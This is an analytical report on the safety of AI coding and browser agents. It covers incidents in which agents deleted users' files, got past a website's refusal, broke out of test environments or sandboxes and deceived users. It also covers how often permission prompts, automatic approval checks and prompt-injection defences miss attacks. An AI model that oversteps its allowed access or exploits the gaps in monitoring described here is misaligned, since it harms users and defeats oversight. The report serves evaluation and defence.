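An agent can do this kind of damage without a cloud account. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported missing files and databases, according to press accounts collected by the AI Incident Database. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model had tried to get a temporary folder by changing the setting that programs use to find the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

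Sottiaux said this was most common when Codex ran with full access, without a sandbox or automatic review. A sandbox that let the agent write only in the project folder would normally have blocked the same faulty command. In that statement, Sottiaux didn't address the reports about databases or say whether the users recovered their files.

An agent can go wrong even with a clear instruction. In a case from September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere, in this case the originals. When Claude cleaned up the test folder, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files, along with about 7,300 that it was supposed to delete. It also destroyed the Git history that the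 developer could have used to restore the live files. Claude then told the developer what it had done.

This case is less well documented than the others. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* traces it to one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. But the mechanism is plausible, and ordinary cleanup scripts can make the same error.

### OpenAI's disclosures

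By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two that involved web research. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. In the other, a model looking for public data accessed and changed an organization's internal systems.

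The hospital case is a clearer example of overstepping than most deletions, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its actions might be unethical, and continued. Another model, which graded the work, didn't consistently flag this behavior and marked some of the responses correct. Training a model on scores like these can reward it for getting answers by unauthorized means.

OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how often Codex does such things for customers, who use different safeguards and often need the agent to be online.

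The research organization METR has made a broader collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 incidents in which an agent knowingly went against its user's intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived the user in some way, but it never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

The collection can't show which company's agents overstep most. METR took 21 of the cases from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post, so a company that publishes more about its failures appears more often. METR also says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

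### How often serious harm occurs

There is no good public estimate of how often coding agents cause serious harm in everyday use. The closest is a comparison that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that automatic approval would become the default for many Claude Code users. It covers sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had let the company use their data.

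A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe the harm was. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that a deletion the user ordered wouldn't count against the agent.

Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically approved ones. Anthropic found a higher rate in the manually approved sessions at every severity level it tested.

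These percentages are shares of the sessions Anthropic flagged as suspicious, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what fraction it flagged. If it flagged one session in a thousand in both modes, serious unrequested harm would occur in 63 of every million manually approved sessions and 24 of every million automatically approved ones. But if it flagged automatically approved sessions three times as often, that second figure would be 72, and automatic approval would look slightly worse than manual approval.

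Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A cautious developer might switch to manual approval before working on a live database, which would put more of the dangerous jobs in the manual group. The accounts that share their data may not be typical either. Companies with sensitive systems, for example, could be less likely to share it.

The grades are also uncertain because a model assigned them. It had to judge whether a request like "clean up old branches" covered what the agent did, and agents get the same kind of judgment wrong. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human reviewers. If the grader made similar errors in both groups, the gap between them could still be real even though the exact percentages were wrong.

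The 6.3% figure shows that serious harm can get past manual approval. In those sessions, either the user approved the harmful command or an earlier rule let it run without a prompt.

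## What permission prompts and automatic approval catch

A permission prompt lets the user stop a harmful action before it runs. The developer in Forever's test of Cursor could have refused the unfamiliar package, and Zenity's victim could have removed Google Drive from Claude's plan. Both attacks needed the user's approval, so how well prompts protect users depends on how often people refuse requests they should refuse. Several studies from 2026 tried to measure this.

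### What a 97% approval rate shows

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, it had put the share at 93%. Users approve only 61% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

Many people have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about terminal commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. By June, about half of the users of the terminal version had written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data as easily as a terminal command can.

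The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve carelessly, because nearly everything a coding agent asks to do is harmless and should be approved. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. Claude Code's users refuse about 30 requests in a thousand, which might include every dangerous request or none of them.

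The gap between prompts and plans is also hard to interpret. Anthropic takes it as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as wanting a different design or a smaller change. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of edited files also give users the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

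### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about it. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys, so they probably read requests less carefully than these figures suggest. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

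In the same survey, about three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, the ones most likely to do damage. If they do this in practice, they could click through hundreds of routine prompts and still catch the few dangerous ones.

But looking closely helps only if the prompt contains the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when installing an app. It argues that agents add a new difficulty, because the action itself may not include the information needed to judge it. For example, a command to delete a storage volume by its ID doesn't show whether the volume holds test data or a company's live database.

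*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports fall into both groups. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

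### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence on whether people notice a dangerous command comes from an experiment that Anthropic published with the August usage figures. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

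Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with how Claude Code's automatic approval handled the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Automatic approval blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved, but it allowed six that a tester had refused. Both therefore caught the same 137 commands, and 110 got past both. Combining the two would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than automatic approval alone.

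People also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's refusal rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Some parts of the design probably made the testers perform worse than they would at work. They had nothing of their own to lose, so they may reasonably have thought that a destructive command in a throwaway environment didn't matter, and because their pay depended on getting through the session, they had a reason to keep clicking. A developer whose own customer database is at stake might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

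The experiment also tested only one kind of event, a single command that was obviously dangerous. This may be close to the best case for an automatic check, which can recognize such a command without knowing much about the project. The result doesn't show how either side would handle a command that is fine in one project but disastrous in another. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts each side refused during the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's separate test on ordinary work, described below, suggests that automatic approval doesn't block everything.

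The drop from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall result. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the early and late groups or whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, in which case the late group would have contained more careless people from the start.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made automatic approval the default for many users. An independent repeat with developers working on their own code would be much stronger evidence. Still, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse it. If developers at work caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would catch about 41% of them, less than half of what the automatic check caught.

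People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. In a second group, a model let some harmless actions through and passed the rest, including all seven oversteps, to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the oversteps.

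Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were oversteps. A developer may see hundreds of prompts, written as commands, before a dangerous one comes up. The two studies also counted different things as failures. Most of Yan's participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they liked the idea. The 59.6% and 13.6% figures therefore don't measure the same ability, but together they suggest that people refuse more when prompts are few and easy to understand.

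### Automatic approval in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code

With automatic approval, a second AI model decides whether to allow an action, instead of the user. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, this model checks potentially risky actions against the user's request. It either allows each action or blocks it and sends the agent the reason. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

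Auto mode also disables users' broadest standing rules, such as those that allow anything run through Python. Someone with such a rule may therefore have more actions checked after switching to automatic approval than before.

OpenAI added a similar setting, Auto-review, to Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, and that the reviewing agent judges only requests to do something outside it. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. Each of those 720 requests would have interrupted somebody under manual approval. The reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

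The reviewer thus approved about 99% of requests, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users, even though software doesn't get tired of prompts. Neither figure alone shows how many dangerous requests get through.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that automatic review can make mistakes and should complement a well-designed sandbox, not replace it. Making the sandbox too permissive also reduces what the reviewer can check.

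Qwen Code also has an auto mode, in which a model checks every terminal command. Like Claude Code's checking model, it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls. This keeps text planted in a web page or file from reaching the model directly. But if the agent learned from an earlier result who owns something, the model may not have that information when it checks a command to delete it. Codex's reviewer has access to shortened results and can look up some facts.

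### Published error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic tested automatic approval on 52 real cases of overstepping from its own employees' sessions. It missed 17% of them, about nine cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test included only cases that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterward, so it left out overstepping that nobody noticed.

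The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at exfiltration. In the other direction, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

These rates partly reflect Anthropic's choice to miss more oversteps in order to block fewer harmless actions. The check runs a quick pass that errs toward blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. On its own, the quick pass would have missed only 6.6% of the real oversteps, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. Adding the slower pass cut these false alarms to about one-twentieth as many. A check that blocked one harmless action in 12 would interrupt work so often that many users might turn it off.

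In August, Anthropic reported on a two-week project in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the check, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure somewhat understates the miss rate on new attacks because it includes attacks Apollo had already shared with Anthropic. But in a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the shared examples. Anthropic cautions against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

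Trębacz and colleagues report a similar figure for Codex, whose reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overstepping. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code's automatic approval missed 81% of unauthorized actions on 128 deliberately ambiguous operations tasks.

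### Why the error rates differ so much

A later study of the same 128 tasks explains much of the gap. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The automatic checks missed 54%, 93% and 80% of unauthorized actions, respectively.

Of the 143 unauthorized actions the three agents proposed, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to clear out old files without saying that colleagues' files should stay. The researchers' answer key contained the rule, but the check had no access to it. By contrast, Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that somebody had already recognized as wrong, and the commands in its experiment were clearly dangerous whatever the user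 had asked for.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change. They put the same recorded actions to each tool's check again, with and without this sentence:

| Tool | Unauthorized actions missed: original request | Unauthorized actions missed: rules stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | Authorized actions blocked: rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
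| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the 54% in the first run because the check's results can vary for the same action. In three rounds on the same 24 unauthorized actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16. The comparison between tools is also rough, because each check was applied to its own agent's actions and Codex was running GPT-5.5, no longer OpenAI's newest model.

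Stating the rules helped the agents even more than it helped the checks. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules in the request, they proposed no unauthorized actions. But using a stronger model for the check didn't reliably help. With the original requests, a stronger model in Codex missed 82 of the 84 unauthorized actions, while the usual model missed 77.

The missing rules only partly explain the failures. Anthropic says Claude Code's check should treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. An unclear request is therefore a reason to block or ask, but the check often did neither. The researchers also took their rules from the answer key, so the rules were always complete and correct. Users would have to think of the rules in advance, and people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them.

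None of these studies gave the ambiguous tasks to people. A user has one advantage over the automatic check, because the user may know that certain files belong to a colleague without having written it down. But this only helps if the prompt makes clear whose files the command would delete and the user reads it.

### Is a tired reviewer better than none?

The main argument for automatic approval is that it replaces permission prompts, which work badly. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, was skeptical in March, arguing that an AI-based check can't give the same firm guarantee as a sandbox with fixed limits. After the August results, Willison accepted that automatic approval is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also supports automatic approval,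 though it is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Fewer prompts might even make the remaining ones work better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each question. In the model, asking about every action can be less safe than asking only about the riskier ones, because routine questions leave the reviewer with less attention for the dangerous ones. This result is calculated, not observed in real people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

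The opposing argument is that automatic approval removes the last point at which a person has to agree. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The experiment can't establish how many people do this. Few of its paid testers did, but nearly half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they do.

Automatic approval also changes how people use agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro often has three or four sessions going at once, and once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A safer check can still lead to more harm in total if the agent does much more work. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through about eight times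 as many dangerous commands as the automatic check did. At those rates, automatic approval would let through more dangerous actions in total only if agents attempted more than eight times as many. If developers at work are more attentive than the testers were, a smaller increase would be enough.

Longer sessions also weaken another safeguard, human supervision. Resilient Cyber describes Anthropic research in which experienced users let Claude Code approve everything in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the share among new users. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. That can work well during the day, but nobody is there to intervene when a session runs overnight.

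The value of automatic approval depends largely on what a user would otherwise do. It adds a check to the quarter of sessions that start with prompts off, and it is probably an improvement for developers who click through prompts without reading them. The evidence doesn't support giving up manual review for careful work on a live system, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Vorwerck interviewed a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but turns it off and checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production.

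## Why testing before release misses risks

Anthropic has published attack success rates for Claude in Chrome, its extension for the user's own browser, since a small pilot in August 2025. An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their harmful goal. The results show progress, but also how much a test can miss.

### From 23.6% to zero

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reported results on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one case, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for a cleanup for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's messages without checking first. Anthropic ran these tests in a mode where Claude mostly acts without asking permission, so they don't show how many attacks a user would have stopped.

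In November 2025, Anthropic used a different test, in which an automated attacker combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 8.0% of the time alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

When the extension became generally available in August 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack from the original test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without extra safeguards. It retired that test and used a harder one, with attacks from professional red-teamers. On the harder test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 3.8% of the time without the extra safeguards. With the full safeguards, the rate was 0% for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5. These safeguards combine automatic approval with probes that scan incoming content for signs of an attack.

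With each major release, Anthropic also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests. The 2026 system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 include similar browser tests.

| Published | Test | Model | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
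| July 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Original test, repeated | Opus 5 | 0% | Not reported |
| August 2026 | Harder test | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Harder test | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

The rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend from 23.6% to zero. With the best safeguards of November 2025, for example, Opus 4.5 failed 1.4% of the time on that month's test but 16.7% of the time on the harder test, about 12 times as often. Anthropic had also changed the model's thinking settings and the grading method. The new grading produces fewer false positives, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

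How much a safeguard helps also depends on the test. The safeguards in the 2025 pilot cut successful attacks by about half in the original test. In November's test, the launch safeguards cut the attack success rate for Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 10.7%, a drop of less than a quarter.

Comparisons within a single test are more reliable than comparisons across tests. On the harder test, Opus 5 on its own failed far less often than Opus 4.5, so the improvement is real. But newer models aren't always better. In the July test, Mythos 5 failed 29.7% of the time without safeguards, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

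### The Trajectory Labs comparison

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one 10 times. An attack succeeded if the agent did something irreversible and harmful, such as leaking private data or helping with financial fraud.

Anthropic published the results in August 2026. With automatic approval on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In Codex with Auto-review, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

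Trajectory Labs also ran the agents with these checks off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.03% of the time, while the three Claude models averaged 0.09%, or about two failures in 2,160 attempts. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these Claude models resisted this set of attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but weak evidence about Claude Code's automatic approval, because there were almost no successful attacks for it to block. Codex's Auto-review had more attacks to block, and it cut successful attacks by about 70%.

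Both agents used the same simple browser connection, which Trajectory Labs had built, so the test didn't include either company's own browser safeguards. The results don't show how often an attack would succeed against somebody using the Codex or Claude extension. Codex's extension, for example, asks before it interacts with each new website, which might have stopped some of the 42 attacks.

The attacks had been developed against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't in the comparison. That could favor either company. They might work better on later Claude models than on OpenAI's models, but Anthropic also had good reason to fix Opus 4.7's weaknesses in those later models.

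The tools were current on July 17, 2026, but OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. After reading the results, Willison wanted more independent confirmation that Claude Code could withstand prompt injection.

The security company Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government center and model developers to build a benchmark covering coding, tool use and control of graphical programs. In the July results, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan later added scenarios and attacks, and in September Opus 5's figure was 4.8%. Fable 5.1 had the lowest figure, at 1.0%, and the lowest for a model from another company was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

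These results support the view that Claude models resist prompt injection unusually well, but they come from Anthropic's system cards and don't cover the complete products. Even the September results don't cover the newest model, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What zero successes can rule out

Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, or one in 240, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of succeeding. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, and 3/720 is about 0.4%.

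But the 720 attempts were 10 repetitions of 72 scenarios, and an agent that resists an attack once will probably resist the same attack again. If the repetitions add no information, the sample is 72 and the upper limit is 3/72, or about 4%. The best limit is between this and the limit for 720 attempts, depending on how much the results vary when the same attack is repeated.

The July browser test suggests that successful attacks cluster heavily in a few scenarios. About 48 of 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded, all in just 11 of the 129 scenarios. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success. So for the Trajectory Labs result, the 4% limit may be closer to the truth than the 0.4% limit.

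A low success rate can still matter when an attacker tries many times. At 0.3% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker can make that many attempts by sending the same email to 1,000 people.

Those 1,000 emails wouldn't be independent, however. A 0.3% average could come from hundreds of attacks that never work and one that often does, and sending 1,000 copies of the one that works could compromise hundreds of users. An attacker who can try the attacks on their own copy of the product will choose that one, so the average can greatly understate the danger. But Anthropic says the attacks that got past its full safeguards all involved low-severity harm.

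VentureBeat reported an older result for Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. Repeated attempts clearly helped the attacker, but some scenarios must have been much harder than others, because 200 independent attempts at 17.8% each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

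The chance that a particular user will be harmed also depends on how often the user's agent encounters an attack. No test before release can measure that, so these figures don't give that chance.

### Attackers who change their methods

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance, while a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its attempts. In September 2026, Anthropic used two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

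The older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. The newer version, which had trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model. With probes on, the rates fell to 0.39% and 18.21%. A customer who saw only the older results would have thought Opus 5 was far safer than the newer results suggest.

The 90.93% rate shows how much a low rate can depend on the attacker's skill, but it isn't a forecast for ordinary use. Shade had practiced on the same 40 scenarios, and a real attacker would usually know less about the target and have fewer chances to try. The test also left out the part of automatic approval that checks the agent's actions.

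Anthropic's browser tests are less demanding in this respect. In the September test, Anthropic tested newer models with attacks from earlier work against Opus 4.7. The 0% result shows that the safeguards stopped those attacks, but not that they would stop an attacker who had spent weeks studying them.

In earlier system cards, Anthropic also reported on a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked its latest model for rewards. The bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready when Anthropic released the model in July, so customers could use it before the bounty results were available.

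### Tools and settings that the test doesn't include

Even if a vendor tests its own browser, it can't test every private tool that customers connect to it. The MCP servers in Zha and colleagues' collection had about nine tools each on average. A developer who connects five such servers has 45 tools, which can form 1,980 ordered pairs, more than 1,600 of them between tools from different servers. Most pairs are harmless, but the vendor has probably never tested the ones that aren't, especially if the customer wrote some of the tools.

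The browser an agent uses after release may also differ from the one used in testing. Trail of Bits found that many AI browsers were weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches. An attacker could use prompt injection to send the agent to a page that exploits one of those unpatched flaws and takes over the browser. A test that measures only whether the model follows planted instructions would miss the browser exploit.

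The model can also change, because an older model may answer in place of Fable 5.1 when a safety filter flags a request as possibly related to dangerous cybersecurity or biology work. In the September browser test without other safeguards, Opus 4.8 took over in about 11% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Roughly one in six attempts succeeded when Opus 4.8 took over, compared with less than one in 100 when no older model did. The filter doesn't flag requests at random, so Opus 4.8 may also have faced harder attacks.

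A test result can be misleading if the test leaves out part of the system customers use. In July, Anthropic reported that the older Shade attacker succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts against Opus 5. In September, it reported 2.68% for the same model, in a test that included the replacement model, Opus 4.8, for the first time. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests, which probably explains much of the difference. The September test was closer to what customers used.

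A feature can also gain new capabilities after a company has approved it. In December 2025, Anthropic connected its Chrome extension to Claude Code, so an agent with terminal access could also use the browser. The pilot's test results predate that connection. In August 2026, Anthropic added automatic approval to the extension, and in October it announced that automatic approval would soon be the default in most of its Claude apps. A company that last reviewed the extension in November 2025 would have approved a version without the Claude Code connection or automatic approval.

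### Why people don't notice the harm

Users may not notice a successful attack, because data theft normally leaves the original data in place and the agent can still finish the user's task. This makes testing before release more important, since developers can't rely on users to report every attack quickly.

Websites also have trouble spotting the theft, because requests from an agent in the user's browser look like the user's own. A new login from a foreign country might trigger a warning, but the PleaseFix attack on Claude used the victim's existing Gmail session, according to SecurityWeek.

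Each log covers only part of what happened. The coding tool can record that the agent opened a page or installed a package, but not necessarily what code from that page or package did afterward. The website can record that someone downloaded a customer list, but not that the agent was following instructions in a comment on another site. To reconstruct the attack, an investigator may need records from the vendor, the user's computer and several websites, and some of those records may no longer exist.

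An attack can also do harm without stealing anything. Trail of Bits showed that a page could put false information into an agent's chat history without the user noticing. A developer might then choose a package or change a security setting based on a false statement that seemed to come from the agent's research. If that caused a problem months later, the developer would probably think they had made a bad decision.

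Even complete logs don't help if nobody checks them for the right thing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, not ordinary coding sessions, but Anthropic already had records of them and didn't find them until that review.

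Similarly, an outside tester caught Fable 5.1 reading files beyond its sandbox. The tester investigated and found that the previous version, Fable 5, had used the same exploit. Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught the recent incidents of this kind.

### Flaws found after release

A flaw that researchers disclose after release doesn't always contradict a good test result. The product, model and type of attack have to match.

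PleaseFix, for example, is a poor match for the failure rates of 0% to 0.3% that Anthropic reported in August 2026. Zenity published the attack that month but had reported it to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic released the models that achieved those rates. The figures for Opus 4.5 with the November 2025 safeguards are more relevant. It failed 1.4% of the time on one test and 16.7% on the harder one. Even that comparison is uncertain, because Zenity didn't name the model or give a success rate.

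Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, which worked up to 80% of the time, is a closer match. It targeted Opus 5 with automatic approval, the same model and setting that had resisted all 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test a few weeks earlier. The attack got Claude's own harmless-looking code to load a malicious file. Willison (2026) accepts a reader's point that this wasn't a typical prompt injection, because Claude didn't follow malicious instructions from the website. Both results can be correct, because the test was about planted instructions and Rehberger used a different method.

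In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the malware and issued a command to stop it, but automatic approval blocked the command. A test that only checks whether automatic approval blocks attacks wouldn't reveal that it can also block the cleanup.

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a different attack that got Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's code while they were checking a software library for security problems. The attack worked with automatic approval on, and the affected models included Sonnet 5, which had also scored zero in the Trajectory Labs test. This attack did use prompt injection, spread across the library's source code. It is therefore stronger evidence than Rehberger's attack that the 72 scenarios missed an important kind of prompt injection, although the versions of Claude Code may have differed.

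Some flaws are outside the scope of these tests. The security company Forever reported the EMBRACE flaw in Claude Desktop on July 23, 2026, one day before Anthropic published the 0% result for Opus 5. The flaw let a local web page read the user's files without involving the model, so even a perfect score on prompt injection would not have ruled it out.

### What a staged release can teach

Anthropic released its browser extension in stages, starting with a pilot for 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. It said that internal testing couldn't reproduce the full range of real browsing, including the requests people make, the sites they visit and the attacks they encounter. The extension reached all Max subscribers on November 24, 2025, and the other paid plans on December 18.

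The main advantage of a small pilot is that early mistakes affect fewer people. If an attacker had targeted each of the 1,000 pilot users once, an 11.2% success rate would have meant about 112 victims, compared with about 112,000 among a million users. Anthropic also had time to improve its safeguards before it expanded the pilot.

But a small pilot can easily miss rare harm. If none of 1,000 users has a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, by the same calculation as before. That would mean 3,000 victims among a million users. The pilot will also miss thefts that its users never notice.

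The choice of early users also leaves gaps in testing. Anthropic asked people with safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups not to join the pilot, and it advised participants to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information. These precautions were sensible, but they meant Anthropic could learn little from the pilot about the users with the most to lose. A company that later gives the extension access to its payment system is still one of the first to try that use.

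Early users also take on risk for the benefit of later users. The pilot's participants had joined a waitlist and could read about the 11.2% rate. But an attack on a participant's mailbox could also expose messages from colleagues and customers, who hadn't agreed to any risk. A vendor can limit this risk by starting with test accounts or sites that hold little private data, but it will then learn less about ordinary use.

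A staged release also helps only if the vendor acts on what it learns. Zenity sent its reports around the time Anthropic was opening the extension to all paid plans. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic still hadn't patched the problem in August 2026, the month the extension became generally available.

Claude Code's change to automatic approval was another kind of staged release. On August 14, 2026, it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans for people who hadn't chosen another setting. It remained optional for Enterprise customers at first, to give their administrators time to review it. Rehberger's attack was public by August 27, so those administrators could consider it before turning the feature on. By then, many individual subscribers were already using automatic approval without having chosen it.

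## How vendors present the features and divide responsibility

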